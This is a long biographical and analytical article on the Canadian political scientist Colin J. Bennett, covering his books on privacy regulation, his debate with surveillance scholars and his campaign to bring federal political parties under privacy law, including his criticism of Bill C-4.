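# Colin J. Bennett: Career, Ideas and Influence on Canadian Privacy and AI Legislation

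## Education, university career and advisory work

Colin J. Bennett is a political scientist and professor emeritus at the University of Victoria in British Columbia, Canada. Since the 1980s he has studied how countries regulate the use of personal data, mostly by comparing their laws and the agencies that enforce them. He has also advised privacy regulators, filed complaints under privacy laws and given evidence to parliamentary committees.

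Bennett's link to AI legislation is narrow. In 2023 he testified on the privacy part of Bill C-27, which combined a new privacy law for business with Canada's first proposed AI law. The government introduced the bill in 2022, but Parliament never passed it.

### Education and university posts

Bennett took his bachelor's and master's degrees at the University of Wales and his doctorate at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign. He began teaching political science at the University of Victoria in 1986, according to his biography in *Privacy Commissioner Creates Expert Access and Privacy Advisory Board* (2011), published by the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner for B.C. ABC BookWorld (2003), a guide to British Columbia authors, lists him as an associate professor, and he was a full professor by 2011. He chaired the department from 2003 to 2009, according to *Bennett,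 Colin*, his entry in EUCAnet's directory of academic experts.

He held five visiting posts elsewhere. He was a fellow at Harvard's Kennedy School of Government in 1999–2000, a visiting fellow at Berkeley's Center for the Study of Law and Society in 2007, and a visiting professor of law at the University of New South Wales in 2010. His visiting post at a centre for law, science, technology and society at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel is missing from his 2011 biography but appears in a University of Toronto lecture notice, IPSI's *The 2016 US Presidential Election* (2016), so it falls between 2011 and 2016. His visiting professorship at Toronto is not in that notice but appears in an undated profile, EPIC's *Colin Bennett*, so it probably dates from late 2016 or after.

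The University of Victoria lists Bennett as "Adjunct and Professor Emeritus", and he remains an associate fellow of its Centre for Global Studies. He was "Professor" until at least March 2022, and by May 2024 CrySP (2024), a privacy and security research group at the University of Waterloo, introduced him as emeritus. Many online profiles still use the older title.

The number of books listed also depends on the age of the profile. Profiles correctly listed five in January 2011 and six in April 2012, and newer biographies list seven. The first five were *Regulating Privacy* (Cornell, 1992), *Visions of Privacy* (Toronto, 1999), *The Governance of Privacy* (MIT Press, 2006), *The Privacy Advocates* (MIT Press, 2008) and *Playing the Identity Card* (Routledge, 2008). *Security Games* (Routledge, 2011) and *Transparent Lives* (Athabasca, 2014) followed. Bennett wrote only *Regulating Privacy*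 and *The Privacy Advocates* alone. He wrote *The Governance of Privacy* with Charles Raab, a professor of government at the University of Edinburgh.

In 2022 he received the Paz Buttedahl Career Achievement Award from CUFA BC, the confederation of faculty associations at British Columbia's research universities. The citation credited him with collaborations across twenty-five countries. *Two UVic scholars to receive CUFA awards in 2022* (UVic News, 2022) described him as an advocate as well as a researcher, and quoted his view that the collection of personal data is "a question of power" and not only a matter of technology or security.

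### The surveillance projects

Much of Bennett's later research came out of two large team projects led by David Lyon, a sociologist of surveillance at Queen's University in Ontario. The federal Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council (SSHRC) funded both.

Bennett was a co-investigator on The New Transparency, a project that began with a grant in 2008. Its subtitle, "Surveillance and Social Sorting", refers to using data to divide people into categories and then treating the categories differently. University Affairs, a magazine on Canadian higher education, described a team from across Canada and abroad that examined nine ways in which surveillance was changing. *Transparent Lives* presents the project's findings for general readers.

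The Big Data Surveillance project followed, funded by a $2.5 million grant that Queen's announced in September 2015. Bennett brought the University of Victoria into it, as UVic News noted in *New SSHRC-funded study on ethics of big data* (2015). Part of the worry behind the project was that organisations use large datasets to guess things about people, such as whether someone will fall ill or become a terrorist, and then treat the guesses as facts, as Lyon pointed out in Queen's University's *Surveillance Studies Centre awarded $2.5 million SSHRC grant*. The research ran from 2016 to 2021. The team's final report called for new digital rights and more openness about how organisations collect and analyse data, according to the Queen's Gazette's *Data surveillance accelerated by pandemic* (2022).

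For the project, Bennett studied political parties and what they know about voters. On November 14, 2016, six days after the American presidential election, he gave a lecture in Toronto on whether the winner had had the better data. The grant suited his way of working. He told University Affairs that awards of this type go to socially relevant research supported by outside bodies, giving the privacy commissioner and non-governmental organisations as examples.

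### How data protection law works

Data protection law, which Canadians usually call privacy law, sets rules for collecting, using, keeping and disclosing information about identifiable people. Most of these rules apply to an ordinary sale. A shop that asks a customer for a home address has to explain why, for example to deliver a sofa. It needs the customer's consent, which may be express or, in less sensitive cases, implied by the customer's conduct or silence. The shop should collect no more than the delivery requires and should not use the address for a new purpose without asking again. It has to keep the address accurate and secure, and dispose of it when it is no longer needed for that purpose. The customer can ask to see the file and have mistakes corrected. Someone at the shop has to be responsible for following these rules, and a customer who thinks the shop has broken them can complain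 to a regulator.

In the 1990s the Canadian Standards Association set out these duties as ten principles in a Model Code. Parliament then based the federal privacy law for business, the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act of 2000 (PIPEDA), on those principles. While he was department chair, Bennett told a House of Commons committee that PIPEDA belonged to a "complete family of statutes" that Western countries had passed over thirty years. In his first book, Bennett examined why these countries' privacy laws were so similar.

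Canada divides privacy law by sector and level of government, so a person's rights depend a good deal on which organization holds their information.

| Law | Whom it covers | Who oversees it |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy Act (1982) | Federal departments and agencies | Privacy Commissioner of Canada |
| PIPEDA (2000) | Businesses, in their commercial activities | Privacy Commissioner of Canada |
| B.C. Freedom of Information and Protection of Privacy Act | Public bodies in British Columbia | B.C. commissioner |
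| B.C. Personal Information Protection Act | Businesses and other private organisations in British Columbia | B.C. commissioner |
| Quebec's private-sector law, with the Law 25 amendments | Businesses in Quebec, and provincial parties and candidates | Quebec's access and privacy commission |

Alberta also has a private-sector privacy law. In the three provinces with such a law, it applies instead of PIPEDA to most business within the province. Neither PIPEDA nor the Privacy Act covers federal political parties, as Bennett explained in *Federal Political Parties* (2026).

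Privacy commissioners are the independent officials who oversee these laws. They investigate complaints, publish guidance and comment on proposed legislation, but their powers differ. British Columbia's commissioner can issue binding orders, and the first commissioner, David Flaherty, wrote 320 of them under the province's public-sector act. The federal commissioner has followed what Bennett calls the "ombudsman model", in which the office investigates and makes recommendations that organisations can decline to follow.

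Bennett wants the federal office to have order-making power. He argued for this in *Public consultation on the Privacy Act* (Bennett, 2021), his submission to the Department of Justice's consultation on reforming the 1982 Act. He suspected that the ombudsman model encourages delay, and that organisations would concentrate harder on a complaint if an order might follow. This was only an impression, though he had first-hand experience of waiting on his own complaints. His submission did not compare how long federal and provincial offices take over similar cases, which would be the obvious test.

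The most relevant law outside Canada is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, in force since 2018. It affects other countries by limiting transfers of personal data out of the Union. If the European Commission makes an adequacy finding, meaning that a country protects personal data well enough, companies can send data there freely. Otherwise they need another legal safeguard, usually a set of contract terms.

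The European Commission recognizes Canada's data protection for businesses under PIPEDA as adequate, and in 2021 Bennett thought the 1982 Privacy Act put that status at risk. Although the Act covers government rather than business, he reasoned that the Commission now also examines how easily state agencies can get at the data companies hold, so Canadian firms could lose access to European data because of a weak law on government. The Commission confirmed Canada's status in January 2024 with the Act still in place. The risk was evidently less immediate than he had suggested, although the finding remains open to review.

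Data protection law also covers some uses of AI, and did so well before anyone drafted an AI statute. Article 22 of the GDPR applies to significant decisions that a machine makes about a person without human involvement. Bennett reads it as a right to human involvement and an explanation, though lawyers dispute how far the right to an explanation extends. He complained that the Justice Department's paper contained nothing comparable, and argued that the right is more urgent against government than against business, because an adverse automated decision can deprive someone of a benefit or service. He saw this as an old problem, since Canadians had the same argument in the 1980s and 1990s about "computer matching", in which officials compare separate databases to find people who appear in both.

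### Advice to regulators and governments

Bennett's longest advisory role is with British Columbia's commissioner, on whose external advisory board he still sits. Elizabeth Denham, then commissioner, set up the board on January 24, 2011 because access disputes and privacy complaints were taking up most of her staff's time and she wanted outside help with research, public education and policy. The six founding members included Flaherty, Heather Black, who had worked on drafting PIPEDA, and a former Telus executive who had been responsible for privacy at the company. According to *Advisory Board*, by the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner for B.C., the board spots emerging problems, points out gaps in knowledge and suggests research, all at the commissioner's direction, but it does not decide cases.

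He has also written policy reports for the Canadian government, the Canadian Standards Association, the federal privacy commissioner, the European Commission and the United Kingdom's Information Commissioner. His 2012 report for the federal commissioner examined political parties.

The 2021 submission is a fair example of his advice. Bennett began by asking whether officials who said they wanted to "modernize" the Privacy Act meant stronger protection, in line with what other countries had learned, or more freedom for departments to use large collections of personal data. He hoped for stronger protection and saw the two aims as partly in conflict.

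He also objected to "technological neutrality", the idea that a statute should avoid rules about particular technologies. He argued that some technologies, including some forms of facial recognition, are invasive enough to ban. This seems to conflict with his main complaint about the 1982 Act, that its drafters wrote it for another era, with "records" and separate databanks in mind, because neutral drafting is supposed to prevent that kind of ageing. The two positions are compatible if the definitions stay general while a short list of prohibitions names specific tools. The submission suggests this approach but doesn't fully spell it out.

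Bennett also wanted departments to collect only data that is "necessary", a stricter test than the "reasonably required" standard he was arguing against. He wanted special rules for sensitive data, such as health records and political opinions, and a legal requirement for privacy impact assessments, which document a project's privacy risks before it starts. Federal departments already produced these assessments, but the commissioner had repeatedly found their quality uneven and blamed the lack of a legal duty. Bennett added from experience that the assessments are more likely to work when they are part of something officials have to do anyway, such as buying technology or getting a budget approved.

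He doubted that amendments could fix the Act and asked for a complete rewrite. He also urged Canada to consider joining Convention 108+, the Council of Europe's updated treaty on personal data, which he thought might be an easier model for other countries to adopt than the GDPR.

In April 2012 Bennett also took on an advisory role outside government, joining the advisory board of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a public interest research centre in Washington, at the same time as the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and the law professor Frank Pasquale. EPIC (2012) described its work as drawing public attention to privacy and civil liberties issues, testifying in Congress and filing briefs in American courts. By his own account, Bennett has also filed complaints under several federal and provincial privacy laws, including the 1982 Act. When he describes how Canadian law performs,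 he is therefore both a specialist and a party to some of the arguments.

He has continued to give talks since becoming emeritus, often to people who run privacy programmes in companies and public bodies. Their professional association, the IAPP, lists two talks from 2025 in *Colin Bennett*, one on rival approaches to global privacy protection and one on whether AI in higher education is "Empowering or Irresponsible". He spoke again about federal political parties at the IAPP's Toronto symposium in May 2026.

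## Books on privacy regulation and surveillance

### Why countries passed similar laws

Sweden passed a national data protection law in 1973, the United States in 1974, West Germany in 1977 and Britain in 1984. All four laws follow roughly the same principles, including a right to see and correct one's file and limits on using it for unrelated purposes. In *Regulating Privacy* (1992), Bennett used documents and many interviews to try to explain how four countries with such different political systems came to adopt similar principles.

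The four countries differed in how they enforced their rules. Sweden made organisations get a licence before they could keep a computerised file on people, while Britain asked them to register. West Germany appointed a federal commissioner who could inspect and criticise government departments but could not order them to change. The United States created no privacy agency and left it mostly to individuals to sue.

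Policy convergence is political scientists' term for the tendency of countries' policies to grow more alike. Bennett considered five explanations for it, starting with technology. Governments were buying the same kinds of computer and hearing the same fears about a central databank on every citizen, which may have made similar laws inevitable. This explains the timing of the laws quite well but not their enforcement, since Sweden relied on licences and the United States on lawsuits even though both used the same technology.

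Emulation, in which one government copies another, is hard to prove. A British committee proposed a set of privacy principles in 1972, and an American advisory committee recommended a very similar code a year later. *The Transatlantic Relationship and the future Global Governance*, citing Bennett, says nobody can tell whether or how the British principles influenced the American code.

The evidence is better for what Bennett called elite networking. A small group of experts from several countries knew one another, exchanged ideas and broadly agreed on what a privacy law should contain. Their agreement explains much about the early laws.

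Harmonization, in which governments agree on a common text through an international body, came too late to shape the first laws of three of the four countries. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy market economies, issued privacy guidelines in 1980, and the Council of Europe opened its data protection convention for signature in 1981. By then only Britain had no law. Its government had put off legislating through the 1970s and acted largely because British firms stood to lose data from countries that had joined the convention. Bennett calls this kind of outside pressure "penetration", and Britain is the clearest case among the four.

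No single explanation therefore covers all four countries. Expert contacts matter most for the pioneers, while commercial pressure matters most for the latecomer. Each country's existing legal and administrative habits better explain the differences in enforcement.

Bennett returned to the subject in *Convergence revisited* (1997), two years after the European Union adopted its Data Protection Directive. The directive, which the GDPR later replaced, restricted transfers of personal data to countries without adequate protection, making the kind of pressure Britain had felt a standing rule. In 1999 Bennett and Rebecca Grant edited *Visions of Privacy*, a collection on the policy choices governments faced because of digital technology.

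### The instruments of privacy policy

By 2003, privacy principles were fairly settled, and the harder problem was getting organisations to follow them. In *The Governance of Privacy*, Bennett and Raab (2003) identified four classes of policy instruments for putting the principles into practice. They revised the book in 2006, and in *Revisiting "The Governance of Privacy"* (2018) they examined whether the classes still applied after the rise of social media, smartphones and large-scale data analysis.

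| Class of instrument | Examples | Main change by 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| International | OECD guidelines, Council of Europe convention, EU directive | The GDPR replaced the directive, and European courts became central |
| Legal | National privacy laws and the commissioners who enforce them | Growth from about 43 countries in the mid-2000s to 120 jurisdictions by the end of 2016 |
| Self-regulatory | Company commitments, codes of practice, certified standards, privacy seals | Most now supplement the law and no longer compete with it |
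| Technological | Encryption, anonymous browsing, systems designed to collect less data | The GDPR requires data protection "by design and by default" |

Bennett and Raab thought their four classes of policy instrument still held and that nobody had invented a fifth, but that governments now used them more widely. In the 1990s, countries still chose instruments according to national tradition, so few European countries used privacy impact assessments and only a handful of countries, including Britain and New Zealand, used codes of practice. By 2018, regulators nearly everywhere used the whole range.

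Legal instruments depend heavily on privacy commissioners. The book lists seven jobs for them: ombudsman, auditor, consultant, educator, negotiator, policy adviser and enforcer. Commissioners based a self-assessment on this list in 2007–08. Enforcement had since become more prominent, and commissioners who followed the ombudsman model, such as those in Canada and Australia, faced growing pressure to change it.

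Self-regulation changed the most. In the early 2000s many businesspeople, especially in North America, promoted it as an alternative to legislation. Bennett and Raab wanted companies to take voluntary steps that built on one another, first making a public commitment, then writing it into a code, having an outside body certify their practices, and finally receiving a seal. Comparative studies later found that self-regulation was disappointing where no law backed it. The GDPR now provides for codes, seals and impact assessments, which a company under investigation can use as evidence that it took care.

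Regulators were slower to accept technological instruments. Few had the expertise to judge cryptographic methods, and some lawyers disliked handing the protection of rights to engineers. Attitudes had softened by 2018, but by then researchers had shown that removing names from a dataset can still leave enough detail to identify people. Anonymity became a matter of degree, so organisations needed standards and risk assessments as well as software.

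Bennett and Raab acknowledged that their book had given the United Nations one sentence and left out international courts altogether. In 2014 the European Court of Justice established a "right to be forgotten" in a case against Google, and a year later, in the Schrems case, it struck down the Safe Harbor arrangement under which American companies received European data. Bennett and Raab admitted that they could not have imagined either ruling when they wrote the book.

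They also thought they had paid too little attention to why people adopt an instrument. A company may write a code of practice to limit its legal risk or to make its employees think about ethics, and the code will probably work differently in each case. Similarly, a government that passes a privacy law to satisfy its trading partners may not enforce it the way a government worried about its citizens' privacy would. This makes it harder to measure progress by counting laws.

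### Did the GDPR pull other countries' laws upward?

*The Governance of Privacy* also considers what happens when countries with different rules compete. In the 2006 edition, Bennett and Raab describe a race to the bottom, in which governments relax their privacy laws to attract investment in information technology. Governments may instead keep raising their standards in a race to the top. According to the publisher's description, the book concludes that either outcome is possible, as is something more complicated.

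The GDPR is a good test, because it gives both companies and governments reasons to raise privacy standards. It applies to firms anywhere in the world that offer goods or services to people in the EU or track their behaviour there. Fines can reach €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A multinational may find it simpler to adopt the strictest standard everywhere than to run several systems. Facebook pledged in 2018 to apply the GDPR's standards worldwide, though Bennett's *The European General Data Protection Regulation* (2018) records that the promise did not cover everything or take effect at once. Such decisions can improve privacy protection in a country without any change in its law.

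Governments respond to the EU's adequacy rules. Since the Schrems ruling, another country's data protection has had to be "essentially equivalent" to the EU's. Its rules must work in practice, but they don't have to copy European law point by point. Japan and South Korea were both seeking an adequacy finding in 2018 and have since obtained one.

Bennett concluded that the GDPR extended a long process of "trading up". He argued that European and international rules had served first as templates, then as examples that made countries without a privacy law look like outsiders, and more recently as a means of economic coercion, with each stage building on the one before.

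The number of laws is weaker evidence for this than it appears. About 120 countries already had data protection statutes before the GDPR took effect, so the growth since the mid-2000s happened under the old directive. That growth may reflect the influence of European law in general, but it can't show what the GDPR added. Bennett also called some of the laws "totally symbolic". A better measure would be how commissioners' powers, budgets and decisions changed after 2018 in countries that wanted an adequacy finding, compared with those that did not.

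Other countries also influenced European law. The idea of building privacy into a system's design came largely from Canada, and many of the GDPR's other tools for holding organisations accountable developed mainly outside Europe. The EU was partly exporting ideas back to the countries that had developed them, with heavier penalties added.

Schwartz (2019), an American law professor, pointed to possible reasons for Europe's influence other than coercion, namely an accessible legal model and the success of European ideas in open competition with others. Mercer (2020), in *The Limitations of European Data Protection As A Model*, noted that some scholars doubt Europe is setting the global standard, given how far American and European approaches still diverge. The Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum has a rival scheme in which individual companies obtain certification for their data transfers,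 so no one has to approve a whole country's law. Only four economies had formally joined it by 2018, and critics suspected that its purpose was to undercut the European system.

Canada doesn't fit the theory well. It kept its adequacy finding even though Parliament had not replaced PIPEDA. The threat of losing European data gave reformers an argument, but it wasn't enough to get a new statute passed. The GDPR probably raised the standard on paper and inside large companies. It is much less clear how much it improved protection in countries with weak regulators.

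### Who campaigns for privacy

Experts, officials and companies dominate this account of how privacy laws spread. In *The Privacy Advocates* (2008), Bennett turned to the people who fight surveillance from outside government. He interviewed them using a standard set of questions, and an appendix contains the questions and a list of interviewees. The chapters cover the groups and the individuals in them, then their strategies, disputes and networks.

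Bennett sorted the groups by how central privacy is to their work. Some work only on privacy, some treat it as one important cause among several, and others take it up only when it affects their main concern, as when a consumer group objects to shops tracking purchases. Among individuals, he identified activists, researchers, consultants, technologists, journalists and artists, according to a review by Christopher Parsons (2008), *The Privacy Advocates*. Parsons was Bennett's doctoral student at the time and said so at the start of the review.

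In the last chapter, Bennett considered whether privacy advocates might become a mass movement like environmentalism, and doubted it. Most people don't know how others use their data, so they have little to be angry about. ASIS International pointed out in its review, *The Privacy Advocates* (2013), that politicians who back intrusive schemes seldom lose votes and their opponents seldom gain any. Attitudes also differ between countries. Americans generally accept a census, for example, while some Dutch people have tried to avoid theirs. The advocates had mixed feelings about a more unified organisation or a shared ideology. They tended to form alliances against a particular threat and drift apart afterwards.

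Parsons thought Bennett had been too cautious here. He wanted a firmer view on whether privacy is an individual or a community concern, since legislators may not take it seriously while it looks like a private matter. He suggested that campaigners might borrow from environmentalists and call data breaches "data spills". He also wanted Bennett to trace which stages of policymaking the campaigns had affected. This omission is a serious gap in a book by a political scientist, because readers can't easily tell whether a campaign changed a decision or only coincided with it. Parsons thought advocates had arguably done very little to raise privacy standards internationally, despite some successful campaigns. If he was right, privacy laws spread more because of experts and trade than because of public protest.

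### The dispute with surveillance scholars

Some scholars thought privacy was the wrong cause to organise around. Felix Stalder argued this in *Privacy is not the antidote to surveillance* (2002). He described the usual idea of privacy as a bubble around each person, who decides what information gets in or out, and gave several reasons why this idea fails. Nobody has time to make dozens of careful decisions a day about data collection. People also disagree about what is private, which makes it hard to settle on common limits. And sometimes they want strangers to have their data, for example when they arrive unconscious at an emergency room.

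Stalder's larger objection was about power. A bank customer who waits twenty-five minutes on the phone can't tell whether the lines are busy or the bank has ranked other customers higher. Such ranking is a form of social sorting. The right to correct a file doesn't help this customer, because the data may be accurate and collected with consent. Stalder wanted institutions to answer for how they use information, as democratic governments have to answer for how they use power.

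Bennett (2011) replied to this criticism with *In Defense of Privacy*, published in the journal *Surveillance & Society*. He summarised the critics' objections that the concept of privacy is too narrow, relies too much on liberal ideas about individuals and their rights, neglects discrimination, and depends on images of invasion and intrusion. He accepted that the critics had opened up a broader and more interesting field of research, but thought they often misunderstood how people now talk about privacy and how governments protect it. He argued that privacy had proved extraordinarily resilient as an idea, as a body of policy and as a cause for activists, and told surveillance scholars that they "must learn to live with it".

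His other work gives this reply some support. Data protection law does much more than let people guard a bubble, because it places duties on organisations whether or not anyone complains. The OECD's 1980 guidelines already included a principle of accountability. Stalder was to some extent asking for something the law already provided for, though not always in practice. *The Privacy Advocates* also describes groups with much wider social aims that found privacy a useful way to frame a campaign.

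The journal printed four responses, by Priscilla Regan, John Gilliom, danah boyd and Stalder. In *A Response to Bennett's 'In Defence of Privacy'*, Gilliom (2011) was willing to keep privacy as one part of the politics of surveillance but wanted to drop the "regime" that had grown up around it. Stalder had moved some way towards Bennett. He argued that people now need to make themselves visible to others and that privacy is of limited use for that, but he now called privacy "vital" for reducing the imbalance of power between people and the institutions that collect their data.

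Bennett also conceded some points to his critics. He and Raab had already used the term "privacy paradigm" for the usually unquestioned assumption that privacy is an individual right, which the law protects through consent, access and correction. In their 2018 article, they said this assumption still limited what regulators could do. They noted that the GDPR uses the phrase "social disadvantage" only once and treats people as individuals, without addressing interests that a group might share. They suggested that impact assessments could cover effects on groups and on society. The critics were therefore largely right about social sorting under the law as it stood, though Bennett had good reason to think that reformers could build on that law.

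Kathleen Kuehn (2017), a media scholar in New Zealand, used the idea of a privacy paradigm to argue that concern with privacy crowds out other questions about surveillance. Marwick, in *Privacy Without Power*, objected that privacy conferences promote products and settings for individuals, while surveillance affects particular groups most, such as Muslims after the September 11, 2001 attacks.

### Work with Lyon and others

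Despite his defence of privacy, Bennett worked for years with David Lyon, one of the best-known scholars on the other side of this debate. They edited *Playing the Identity Card* (2008), a collection on national identity schemes in different countries. Identity cards suit both approaches because privacy lawyers can ask who has access to the database behind the card, while surveillance scholars can ask whom officials stop and require to show it.

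Bennett and Lyon then edited *Transparent Lives* (2014) with Kevin Haggerty and Valerie Steeves. UBC Press describes it as a warning to Canadians that surveillance is spreading "mostly unchecked" into every part of their lives. The book also advises readers on how to respond.

In 2019 Bennett and Lyon introduced a collection of articles on elections in the journal *Internet Policy Review*. It followed the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained the data of up to 87 million Facebook users. In *Data-driven elections* (2019), they questioned the common belief that the party with the better data wins. They also classed parties' analysis of voters' data and the targeted messages based on it as forms of surveillance, a description that applies to a party's voter database whether or not it wins votes.

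## The campaign to put federal political parties under privacy law

### What the parties knew in 2012

Bennett studied the parties' exemption from privacy law well before it became a public controversy. He and Robin Bayley, a privacy consultant in Victoria, wrote *Canadian Federal Political Parties and Personal Privacy Protection* (2012) for the federal privacy commissioner. They compared Canada's rules with those of other democracies and tried to work out what the parties knew about voters.

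Most democracies applied their ordinary privacy law to parties. European law classed political opinions as sensitive data, but countries could let parties compile them for elections with safeguards. Britain's commissioner had written guidance for parties and occasionally used enforcement powers to stop their unwanted marketing. Australia exempted parties, though its Law Reform Commission had recommended in 2008 that they follow the same rules as everyone else. The United States had no general privacy statute and gave political speech strong constitutional protection.

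A Canadian party's database starts with the list of electors from Elections Canada, the agency that runs federal elections. The list covered about 24 million people in 2011 and gave parties each voter's name, address and an identifying number. The parties then added what they learned about people's opinions. Garth Turner, a former Conservative MP, described how his team did this in the 2004 campaign. They printed a list of who lived in each house on a street, and each name had a bar code and whatever the party knew of that person's politics beside it. Turner marked down each person's leaning after talking to them, and campaign office staff scanned the codes and typed in the results.

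The Conservatives' database was called CIMS, and the Liberals' was called Liberalist. Parties could also buy commercial data that sorted neighbourhoods into types. One such system divided Canadians into 66 segments by demographics, lifestyles and values. Combining these sources allows micro-targeting, or sending different messages to small groups of voters, or even to individuals, based on what the party knows or guesses about them. Canada's electoral system rewards this because a small swing in a few close districts can change who governs.

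The Canada Elections Act restricted how parties could use the voters list, but no federal law governed the information they added to it, such as notes from a doorstep conversation or a name copied from a petition. The parties had written voluntary privacy policies, which Bennett and Bayley found incomplete and inconsistent.

Bennett and Bayley worked mainly from documents and did not interview party officials, so their evidence about the databases was largely anecdotal. They could describe the kinds of information a party might hold, but they knew much less about what any one party held. No regulator had the power to audit the databases.

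### From Cambridge Analytica to a court ruling

The Chief Electoral Officer, who heads Elections Canada, recommended in 2013 that parties follow all ten of PIPEDA's principles. Little happened until the Cambridge Analytica scandal in 2018. The main whistleblower came from Victoria and had once been a data consultant for the federal Liberals, and AggregateIQ, a Victoria company, had developed Cambridge Analytica's election software. A House of Commons committee recommended that privacy law cover political activities.

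Parliament chose a much weaker rule in the Elections Modernization Act of 2018 (Bill C-76), which required parties to publish a privacy policy as a condition of registration. The policy had to describe how the party collected and protected personal information, whether it sold any, and whom people could contact with concerns. The Act set no minimum standard for these practices, so a party could comply by describing whatever it already did.

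The Centre for Digital Rights, an advocacy group founded by the businessman Jim Balsillie, filed complaints with five regulators, covering deceptive marketing, spam, misuse of the list of electors and both federal and provincial privacy law. The British Columbia complaint got furthest. The province's privacy law for private organisations already applied to provincial parties, and in 2019 three residents used it to ask the federal Liberals, Conservatives, New Democrats (NDP) and Greens for the files the parties held on them. They were dissatisfied with the answers and complained to the provincial commissioner. The Liberals, Conservatives and NDP replied that the commissioner had no jurisdiction over them.

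David Loukidelis, a former commissioner acting as the current one's delegate, ruled against the parties in March 2022, and they asked a court to quash his order. While the case was pending, the government put an amendment to the Canada Elections Act into its 2023 budget bill, C-47. The amendment declared that federal law provided a "national, uniform, exclusive and complete" regime for parties' use of personal information, but it added almost no privacy rules. Bennett saw it as an attempt to pre-empt the litigation, since a complete federal regime would leave no room for a provincial one.

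The attempt failed at first. In *Liberal Party of Canada v. The Complainants* (2024), Justice G.C. Weatherill of the B.C. Supreme Court considered the 2023 amendment and upheld the order anyway. A valid federal law prevails over a valid provincial one if nobody can obey both, or if the provincial law frustrates the federal law's purpose. Weatherill found that neither was the case. A party can publish the policy that federal law requires and still show a voter in British Columbia the file it keeps on them. Weatherill also rejected the argument that the provincial law intruded on the protected core of Parliament's power over federal elections.

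The Liberals, Conservatives and NDP took the case to the B.C. Court of Appeal. In May 2026 Bennett thought it might go to the Supreme Court of Canada, though he expected it to become more about federalism and less about privacy as it moved to higher courts.

### Bill C-4 and Bennett's objections

Meanwhile, the government had introduced Bill C-65 in March 2024. It would have repealed the 2023 declaration and set more detailed requirements for the parties' privacy policies, including a duty to report data breaches. The bill died before the 2025 election. That June, the new government introduced Bill C-4, which dealt mostly with the cost of living. Part 4 of the bill brought the declaration back without the breach rule.

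Part 4 lets a party carry out "any activities in relation to personal information", as long as it follows its own policy. Provincial law can't require a party to do more, including showing people their files or correcting errors in them. The exemption is retroactive to May 31, 2000, so it covers the requests that the three British Columbians made in 2019. Unless a court finds the exemption unconstitutional, they seem to have little left to win.

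Bennett's February 2026 *Brief to the Senate Standing Committee on Legal and Constitutional Affairs* argued that Part 4 did not provide the regime it claimed to. He left the constitutional problems to other witnesses, so he said little about the word "exclusive", the only accurate part of Part 4's description of the regime.

Bennett disputed the word "uniform" because each party writes its own rules. Two parties can collect different kinds of data from different sources, share them with different people and secure them differently, and both will comply with the Act. Caroline Simard, who enforces the Act as Commissioner of Canada Elections, made the same point when she told the senators that her office would have to become expert in 15 separate policies, many of them vague and often revised.

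The word "complete" was even easier to criticize, because Part 4 does not require consent, limit what parties collect or give people a right to see and correct their information. Bennett also thought an elections statute was the wrong place for such rules and wanted parties to be covered by privacy law. He had earlier mocked the policy requirements by publishing a privacy policy for an imaginary "Surveillance Party of Canada".

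Enforcement was also weak. The Commissioner of Canada Elections could penalise a party for breaking its own privacy policy but not for having a bad one, and a voter unhappy with the answer from a party's privacy officer had no clear next step. Bennett thought the electoral agencies lacked the expertise to monitor digital campaigns and wanted them to share the work with the federal privacy commissioner, as their counterparts in British Columbia already do.

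Bennett's most practical objection concerned the companies that work for parties. These are businesses, so privacy law applies to them. In 2019 the federal and B.C. commissioners found that AggregateIQ had to take reasonable steps to make sure voters had consented to its use of their data. Under Part 4, the party that supplies the data doesn't have to ask for consent. To meet its duty, a contractor may then have to question its client's lists.

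This affects a sizeable industry. Bennett's brief, citing a 2025 study by the digital rights group OpenMedia, put the number of companies working for Canadian parties at over 90. Three months later, in his Toronto talk, he put it at around 140. Both counts cover federal, provincial and municipal politics, and the companies include pollsters, advertising agencies, database managers and fundraisers. Bennett did not explain the difference, but fifty new firms are unlikely to have appeared in three months. The project had been publishing since July 2024, when *Federal political parties collecting sensitive voter data in a regulatory void* (Schofield, 2024) covered its first report, so the higher number probably comes from further searching of campaign spending records.

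### The parties' case

Lawyers for the Liberals, Conservatives and NDP defended Part 4 before the same Senate committee. They wanted one national rule, partly because they regard communication with voters as inseparable from federal elections and partly for practical reasons. Alexis Levine, for the Liberals, said it was unrealistic to expect volunteers to comply with as many as 14 overlapping laws. Bennett agreed that a single set of rules would be better but said Part 4 did not provide one. The figure of 14 is also mostly hypothetical, because by Bennett's account only British Columbia and Quebec apply privacy law to parties.

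The parties also argued that strict rules would discourage volunteers. Bennett answered that there was no evidence of this from countries where privacy law covers parties, but he offered no figures on volunteering. The parties' claim could be tested in British Columbia, where provincial parties have campaigned under such a law for years.

Levine's more specific worry about access rights was that one campaign could tie up another by flooding it with requests during an election. The concern seems reasonable, but the law could address it by letting parties refuse abusive requests, as the Centre for Digital Rights suggested. Lawyers for the Liberals and the NDP told the committee that their parties had shown people the files held on them when asked.

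The parties' broadest argument was that they are not businesses and have a duty to engage voters. Bennett accepted that they have special responsibilities, and in his 2012 report he had already called for rules that respected their role in getting people to vote. Other countries have written such rules. British law gives parties some tailored exceptions while leaving voters their basic rights, according to Elizabeth Denham, a former information commissioner of British Columbia and then of Britain. Canada's privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, thought implied consent could be enough when a party uses information in ways people would expect, though not for sensitive data. The parties' argument is a much better reason to adapt privacy law to them than to exempt them from it.

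In March 2026 the government's House leader, Steven MacKinnon, further weakened the case against regulation by saying that the Liberals already "essentially comply with PIPEDA". If so, a legal duty to comply would require them to change little.

Bennett called the main parties' joint resistance "cartel-like", meaning that competitors had cooperated to protect a resource they all rely on. He thought common rules would threaten the larger parties most, because they can afford the best data. The much smaller Green Party supports bringing parties under privacy law, which fits his explanation.

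The public seems to be on Bennett's side, although few people have thought about the question. He presented results from an Ipsos survey of 2,000 Canadians in which 70 per cent did not know that federal parties are exempt from privacy rules that apply to many other organisations, and about 68 per cent preferred legislated rules with independent oversight. The graphic he used also asked people to sign a petition, so the campaign had chosen which results to show. Many respondents must have formed their opinion during the survey, and that opinion may not affect how they vote.

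### What Parliament did

The Senate committee heard six hours of testimony, all on February 12, 2026. It agreed with the government that parties needed one national regime, but a majority of its members did not think Part 4 was good enough. They recommended removing it, splitting it from the rest of the bill or giving it an expiry date.

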